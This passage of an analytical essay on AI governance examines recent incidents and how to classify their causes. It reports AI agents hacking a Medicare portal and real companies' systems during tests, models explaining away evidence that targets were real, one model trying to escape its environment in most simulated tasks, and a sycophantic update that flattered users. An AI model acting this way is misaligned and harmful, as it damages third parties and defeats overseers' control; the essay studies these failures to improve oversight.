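The governance duties come closest to treating organizational failure as a separate source of risk, because a company can break them before anything goes wrong. A developer falls short of the EU code if it has not decided who is responsible for a serious risk, even if its model works perfectly. SB 53 depends more on what each company promises. A large developer that ignores its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it may weaken the framework if it publishes and explains the change.

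The whistleblower rules only partly address the problem of scattered knowledge. SB 53's protections cover employees whose job involves managing the most serious risks. The contractor's labelers who saw GPT-2's obscene output while OpenAI's researchers slept would probably not have qualified. Protecting the person who reports a risk also doesn't make an executive act on the report.

Incident reporting also has gaps. OpenAI's agents once wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the episode did not fit neatly into either of the EU code's relevant categories, security breaches and serious harm. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behavior.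 OpenAI did not discuss the episode publicly until Reuters published a story about it.

In August 2026, a group of US state attorneys general blamed OpenAI directly after its models broke into several computer networks during a security test. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) accuses the company of running the experiment "without reasonable controls or oversight" and refers to its "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe. Inability suggests negligence, while unwillingness suggests recklessness or worse. The company can be held responsible in the letter without settling which applies, though a criminal court might have to decide.

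### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament:

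| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacks into the Medicare portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a review of billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
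| September 11 | The agency notices the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor but objected to how long OpenAI took to disclose the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government described the disclosure as inadequate, and that OpenAI apologized and admitted it should have responded better.

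The agent's behavior and the company's delay are separate failures. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told the agency whose system was vulnerable. That delay is a failure whether the break-in was an accident or a sign of misaligned goals, and retraining the model to prevent another break-in would not address it. A duty to warn those affected applies to the company, because only the company can decide to send the warning.

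Under such a duty, a deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would cover the 29 days but not the time it took to discover the breach, which was up to 54 days. To shorten that time, the law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents. The warning then took another nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office, so the government needed a better way to receive it. This delay was an organizational failure on Australia's side, although OpenAI could have chosen a more suitable recipient.

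The American and European rules would have helped little. Most of SB 53's reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the breach would probably not have counted. The EU code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but those reports go to European authorities.

In November, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. The review recommended only that ministers "consider" compulsory reporting with fixed deadlines. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes Albanese's plans to go further, with a regulator that could penalize companies for failing to notify the government quickly, withholding their models from independent checks or breaching security duties. The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027.

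The review also suggested a new offense of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if an AI model it developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. British law already has a similar offense for bribery. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors don't have to show that any manager knew about the bribe.

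Such an offense would fill a gap that AI agents have made more important. Australia's Criminal Code already allows a court to find a company at fault because its culture encouraged or tolerated a crime. But an employee, agent or officer must normally have committed the act, and an AI system is probably not legally an agent. According to a Guardian report cited by Bot Mutiny, OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach, although Albanese had said in September that it would face legal consequences. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that the people running AI companies should be criminally liable, because fines would not deter such rich companies.

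Harsher penalties could discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and a company that expected prosecution for whatever it found might search less thoroughly. The review partly anticipated this problem, recommending that the government explore legal protections for developers that report incidents and near misses. A test of reasonable steps could also help if courts treated a thorough search as one of those steps and a failure to search as evidence of negligence.

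## Four recent cases classified in each way

In the Medicare breach, a model broke into a system and a company was slow to report it. Four other cases from 2025 and 2026 mix technical and organizational causes in different ways, and one has led to no known harm. This section places each case on the scale from component to industry, at the highest level where someone could have prevented the harm with what they knew at the time.

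### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's general instructions that night, and on Monday they began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

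OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's own review of the launch. It describes these checks:

| Check before launch | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good results |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem |
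| A test for sycophancy | None existed, although staff had discussed the risk for a while |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | They mostly looked for harm by malicious users |

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions justified holding back an update that had good numbers. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

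The case involved a technical fault. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Willison (2025) likened OpenAI's review to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". Someone who reads the case as a technical failure would rebalance the rewards and write a test for sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published a few days before the full review, proposed mostly remedies of this kind, such as better training and more guardrails. These remedies were sensible, but carrying them out would not have revealed that testers had raised doubts before the launch.

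The case also meets both conditions for an organizational failure. OpenAI's own testers had noticed that something seemed wrong, and a different rule for approving launches would probably have stopped the update. The company has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when the evidence is subjective and the trial results look good. Its old process had much the same gap as the usual categories of risk, in that it could stop a model that helped criminals more easily than one that treated ordinary users badly.

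Hindsight may make the warning look clearer than it was. The testers' complaint was vague, and OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. If they often had, giving them a veto would block many harmless updates. Focusing on the approval rule could also distract from the new reward, which would keep pushing later versions toward flattery.

The structural argument is that any company that trains its models to please users will be tempted to let them flatter. If so, a test that every developer had to pass would do more than reform at OpenAI. This is plausible, but the review does not mention competitors, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so it evidently had some freedom to act despite market pressure. The scale's rule puts the case at the company level. Listing the causes by level has the advantage of including both the reward and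 the approval rule, but it does not show which to fix first.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. It found three in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems, and in August it found a fourth, which dated from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

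All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, the company Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains, a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. The models then behaved differently:

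| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company that shared a name with the fictional target | Recognized that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
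| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Explained them away at first, then stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

Anthropic revised its classification of these events within about six weeks. On July 30 it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, on the grounds that the models had believed they were in a simulation. By August 31 it blamed both operational security and the models' behavior (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September it withdrew its claim about what the models believed, and judged that they had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the target was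 real, the model carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The incidents required both the misconfiguration and the model's behavior. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the test environments had been sealed. A model that stopped at the first sign of a real target would have done little damage, even through an open connection. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. If those rates held in real systems, using a newer model would prevent about five eighths of the harm from an open connection, while closing the connection would prevent all of it. Both fixes would prevent some of the same harm, so these figures are not shares of the blame. Anthropic is cautious about the lower rate, partly because the newer models acted harmfully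 only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

Classifying these incidents as accidents suggests closing the connection and retraining the models, but it doesn't explain why nobody noticed the open connection until July, even though the earliest known incident dates from January. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, and that its major effort that spring to improve security had missed tests run by outside partners. Checking the connection before each test would have been easy, so this part of the case is fairly clearly an organizational failure. Anthropic now asks partners to make that check, to state exactly which systems a model may attack, and to monitor tests as they run.

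The company's decisions probably affected the models' behavior too. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for respecting limits, for example by accepting that a task is impossible. Employees found the version without these exercises much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. In a later comparison, a model trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while Mythos 5 averaged 4.1.

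This decision is harder to call an organizational failure, because Anthropic had little evidence at the time that the exercises worked and some weak evidence that they made models lazy. But the case shows that an apparent component fault can have its origins in an organization's earlier decisions, which retraining the model would not reveal.

Treating a case as an organizational failure can also be misleading, as it was in July, when Anthropic expressed cautious optimism that tighter controls on testing, together with continued work on alignment, could overcome the problem. In later tests, the behavior also appeared outside hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its environment in about 60% of runs of simulated software tasks, which sealing every cybersecurity test would not have prevented.

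Other developers disclosed similar incidents that summer, which suggests that another company in Anthropic's position might have failed too. Anthropic concludes that the problem is structural and wants a lawful, verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. But the companies may only have shared a mistaken belief, since Anthropic concedes that tests with only fictional targets may have appeared to carry little risk. A general slowdown would not necessarily correct that belief, and checking a connection takes too little effort for competition to explain why nobody did it. Competition may better explain why Anthropic gave usability so much weight when it chose a version of Mythos 5, although the company does not cite competition as a reason.

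On this scale, the incidents belong at the company level, specifically between two companies, as with the missing runway notice before the Comair crash. Either company could have discovered the open connection. Listing a technical, an organizational and an industry cause would still not establish which of them had to check.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in how people classify the incidents. The evaluation organization METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

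### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. US lawmakers wrote in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) that the strike had reportedly killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children. Other counts range from 157 (a United Nations mission) to 182 (Iranian state media).

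Investigators submitted the Pentagon's findings to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, in April, according to the television station KEYT. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by November 26. Most of what is known about events inside the US military therefore comes from unnamed officials. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

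The first accounts appeared in March. Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* describes a preliminary military finding that officers had generated the strike's coordinates from outdated intelligence, which still listed the school as part of a neighboring Iranian base. People who spoke to The New York Times (2026) thought the strike probably reflected a common human error in wartime.

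In July, sources told CNN that warnings had been ignored before the strike on the school in Minab. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, satellite images had shown a fence between the school and the base about ten years earlier, but analysts could not update all the target information before the attack. Consortium News' *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (2026) reports that two of the sources accused senior commanders of ignoring the warnings to avoid delaying the target lists.

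In September, Bloomberg added two more causes, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. It cited officials involved in the unreleased review, according to Erfan's newsletter summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, had recommended the site. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026).

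Palantir could be right and the military could still have relied on Maven too much. If the software passed on an old record as its designers intended, it had no component fault, and the mistake was to act on its output without checking the record. Under an organizational reading, the deployer is then responsible. The developer could share responsibility if, for example, the software didn't show officers how old a record was, but no published evidence shows whether it did.

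Classifying the strike as an accident suggests better data as the remedy. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This might help, because software that compared old records with recent images could well have detected a fence that had stood for a decade. But if staff already trusted AI too readily, a second system could give them another reason not to check the intelligence themselves. It would also do little to stop a commander from disregarding a warning.

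If the strike is classified as an organizational failure, the priority would be a rule that nobody may approve a target until someone has recently checked its record, and that a serious warning puts the target on hold. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for reform of this general kind, along with accountability. Reform and accountability can conflict, because blaming the targeting process as a whole may obscure what particular commanders knew, which matters a great deal if the strike was a war crime.

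The argument for a structural classification rests on time pressure and staffing, since no commercial rival was involved. The United States and Israel started this war, so although wars reward speed, their commanders had more control over the schedule than those of a country under attack would have had. Staff cuts are a better example of a structural cause because officers could not reverse them on their own. Congress could restore those posts or require the military to publish its investigations. But a purely structural explanation leaves out the choice that CNN's sources describe, which commanders apparently could have made differently.

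The strike's place on the scale depends on whether senior commanders received the warnings, which is disputed. If they did, the case belongs at their level or above. If not, it belongs with those who maintained the records or passed on information. Successive press reports have placed the cause at higher levels, first in a record, then with commanders, then in staffing. Investigators may have learned more, or different officials may have chosen to talk. One official quoted by KEYT described failures that went back years and involved several layers, which is a reason to list causes at each level rather than choose one.

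### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

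The dismissals are not an organizational failure as defined here, because no AI system is known to have caused harm as a result. They could still be a risk source, which by the ISO definition need not have caused harm yet. The possible weakness on OpenAI's account is that employees were careless with sensitive information, and on the researchers' account it is that their former colleagues may now keep quiet about dangers they notice.

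Whether a latent condition exists depends more on how the remaining staff reacted to the dismissals than on whether the dismissals were justified. Justified or not, a dismissal can frighten people or make them speak up more. An outside reviewer could compare how often staff raised safety concerns before and after October, and how often those concerns changed a decision. The reviewer would also need an anonymous survey, because fewer reports might mean fewer problems or more fear.

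A list of accidents would not include any of this until something went wrong, and by then the connection might be impossible to prove. On a structural reading, the problem is that evaluators such as METR depend on developers for information. The remedy would be a legal right for staff to speak to approved evaluators, since laws that protect people who report serious dangers might not cover routine contact. But a company can also allow this contact without a law requiring it. Anthropic agreed to let its employees share confidential information with METR during the investigation of its cybersecurity incidents. That agreement covers particular events, so it is only modest evidence that OpenAI could have made a broader one.

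The scale places the condition inside the company and could connect it to evaluators and the law, but an analyst has no accident to trace back from. Almost any dismissal could count as a risk source, so one is worth recording only if it has a plausible path to harm and if some observation would justify removing it from the list. For example, a researcher might see a model evade its monitors and say nothing, and the company might then release it.

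### What incident data can show

These four cases were chosen because people wrote about them, so they can't show how common organizational failures are. The largest recent attempt to learn from many incidents at once is *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, March 2026). It combines 9,705 news articles from three public collections: the AI Incident Database, a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the AIAAIC repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI and automation.

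The researchers used the language model GPT-5-mini to find what people had done in response to each incident. After some manual review, they had responses from 6,893 articles, or about 71%. The model grouped the responses, and the researchers compared its groups by hand with an existing taxonomy. That taxonomy had 23 kinds of response, which other researchers had drawn from published frameworks, and the comparison led to nine more, making 32. The model then gave each article up to five labels, for a total of 23,994 labels.

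About 40% of those labels belonged to the nine new kinds, which include withdrawing a feature, going to court, paying compensation and denying responsibility. Popchanovska and colleagues call this a 67% expansion of the taxonomy. They get 67% by dividing the 9,629 labels of the new kinds by the 14,365 of the old kinds, but the number of kinds grew by only 39%. The result still suggests that frameworks written in advance omit much of what people do after an incident.

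Some of the 32 kinds of response are organizational, such as changes to risk management, protection for whistleblowers and internal investigations. The data can therefore show how often the press reports these responses, but not how often organizations caused the incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues conclude that AI failures rarely come from isolated technical defects. This may be true, but their labels can't establish it because they describe responses, not causes.

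Inferring the cause of an incident from the response to it would be unreliable. An article based on OpenAI's first post about sycophancy would report mostly technical remedies, while one based on the full review would report a new rule for approving launches, even though the update and its causes were the same. GPT-5-mini was also instructed to use only what an article stated, which prevents invention but meant the model could not record a reform that no journalist had heard about.

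The coding also has limits. The researchers checked 300 classified texts by hand and judged accuracy by whether they agreed with one another on a label, which is a weaker test than having people code the same texts separately and calculating kappa. Changing the model's instructions shifted the share of each category by only 1–3%, so the model was consistent, but it could have repeated the same errors. The coding counts articles rather than incidents, so a single incident with heavy coverage may count many times.

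The AI Incident Database comes closer to recording causes. Its *List of taxonomies* contains three schemes used to classify its incidents. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers the harm and the sector where it happened. Another, Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers "technological and process factors", but the main fields shown are the AI's goal, its technology and its technical failure. The third is the MIT taxonomy, and software assigned its labels.

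The MIT labels for 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database list AI as the main cause of 699 (71%), humans as the cause of 281 (28%) and something else as the cause of 8. In the MIT team's collection of published risks, the shares for AI and humans were almost equal. AI's share may be higher among the incidents because news stories describe the system that went wrong more readily than the people behind it, or because the automatic labeling favors AI, rather than because the causes really differ.

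At most 40 of the 988 incidents can belong to the subdomains for competition and governance failure. The five largest domains account for 948, and both subdomains are in one of the remaining two. Competition could contribute to more incidents than this, because each incident is assigned only one domain. A report of a faulty chatbot will usually place the incident under faulty AI, even if the company rushed the release to beat a rival.

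The timing label has a similar weakness. It places 958 incidents after deployment and 22 before. If a company skipped a test in March and hurt a customer in June, the incident would probably count as post-deployment, although the best chance to prevent the harm came before the release.

An extra label for organizational causes would help only if coders had evidence for applying it, and public reports seldom describe a company's internal workings. Investigators knew about Uber's decision to remove its second operators because a government agency had examined the company. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish their reviews, and the accounts of Minab depend on officials who decided to talk. A count based on such material would partly measure openness. Suppose two companies each have 50 incidents with organizational causes. If one company's candid reviews reveal the cause in 40 of its incidents,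 and reporters can establish the cause in only 5 of the other's, the count will show eight times as many such incidents at the more open company.

A yes-or-no label would make this worse by recording missing information as "no". Coders could instead choose among three values: evidence of an organizational breakdown, an adequate investigation that found none, and not enough information. Most incidents would probably get the third. The first would still give a minimum count of incidents involving a breakdown, and the second would show how many incidents anyone had examined properly.

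To estimate the true share, investigators would have to choose incidents at random and obtain internal records for each. Studying only the worst incidents would be easier to justify politically, but investigators would learn little about ordinary ones. Even a perfect sample of incidents would omit organizations that have the same weaknesses but have not yet had an accident, which was Perrow's complaint about accident investigations. Finding these organizations requires inspecting companies, including ones where nothing seems wrong.

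### The four cases compared

| Case | Classification | Remedy it brings forward | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's update | Organizational failure | Let testers' doubts block a launch | A training reward that favors flattery |
| OpenAI's update | Accident | Rebalance the rewards and test for sycophancy | The doubts that testers had already raised |
| OpenAI's update | Structural risk | Require a common test of every developer | OpenAI's freedom to delay the update |
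| OpenAI's update | Scale: company | Change both the rewards and the approval rule | Which change should come first |
| Anthropic's tests | Organizational failure | Check connections and monitor partners' tests | Similar misbehavior in other settings |
| Anthropic's tests | Accident | Close the connection and retrain the models | Why nobody noticed for months |
| Anthropic's tests | Structural risk | Slow development across the industry | Cheap checks that one company can make alone |
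| Anthropic's tests | Scale: between two companies | Repair each layer of defense | Which company had to check the connection |
| Minab strike | Organizational failure | Hold any target with an unchecked record or a serious warning | What individual commanders knew |
| Minab strike | Accident | Update records and add automated checks | Warnings that commanders reportedly ignored |
| Minab strike | Structural risk | Restore staff and require published investigations | Commanders' choices about speed |
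| Minab strike | Scale: senior command, if press reports are right | Make repairs at every level, from records to staffing | How far the placement depends on disputed facts |
| OpenAI's dismissals | Latent condition at most | Check whether staff still raise concerns | Possible carelessness with sensitive information |
| OpenAI's dismissals | Accident | None until harm occurs | The possible weakness itself |
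| OpenAI's dismissals | Structural risk | Give staff a legal right to speak to evaluators | What OpenAI could change by itself |
| OpenAI's dismissals | Scale: company | Trace possible paths from silence to harm | How uncertain those paths are |
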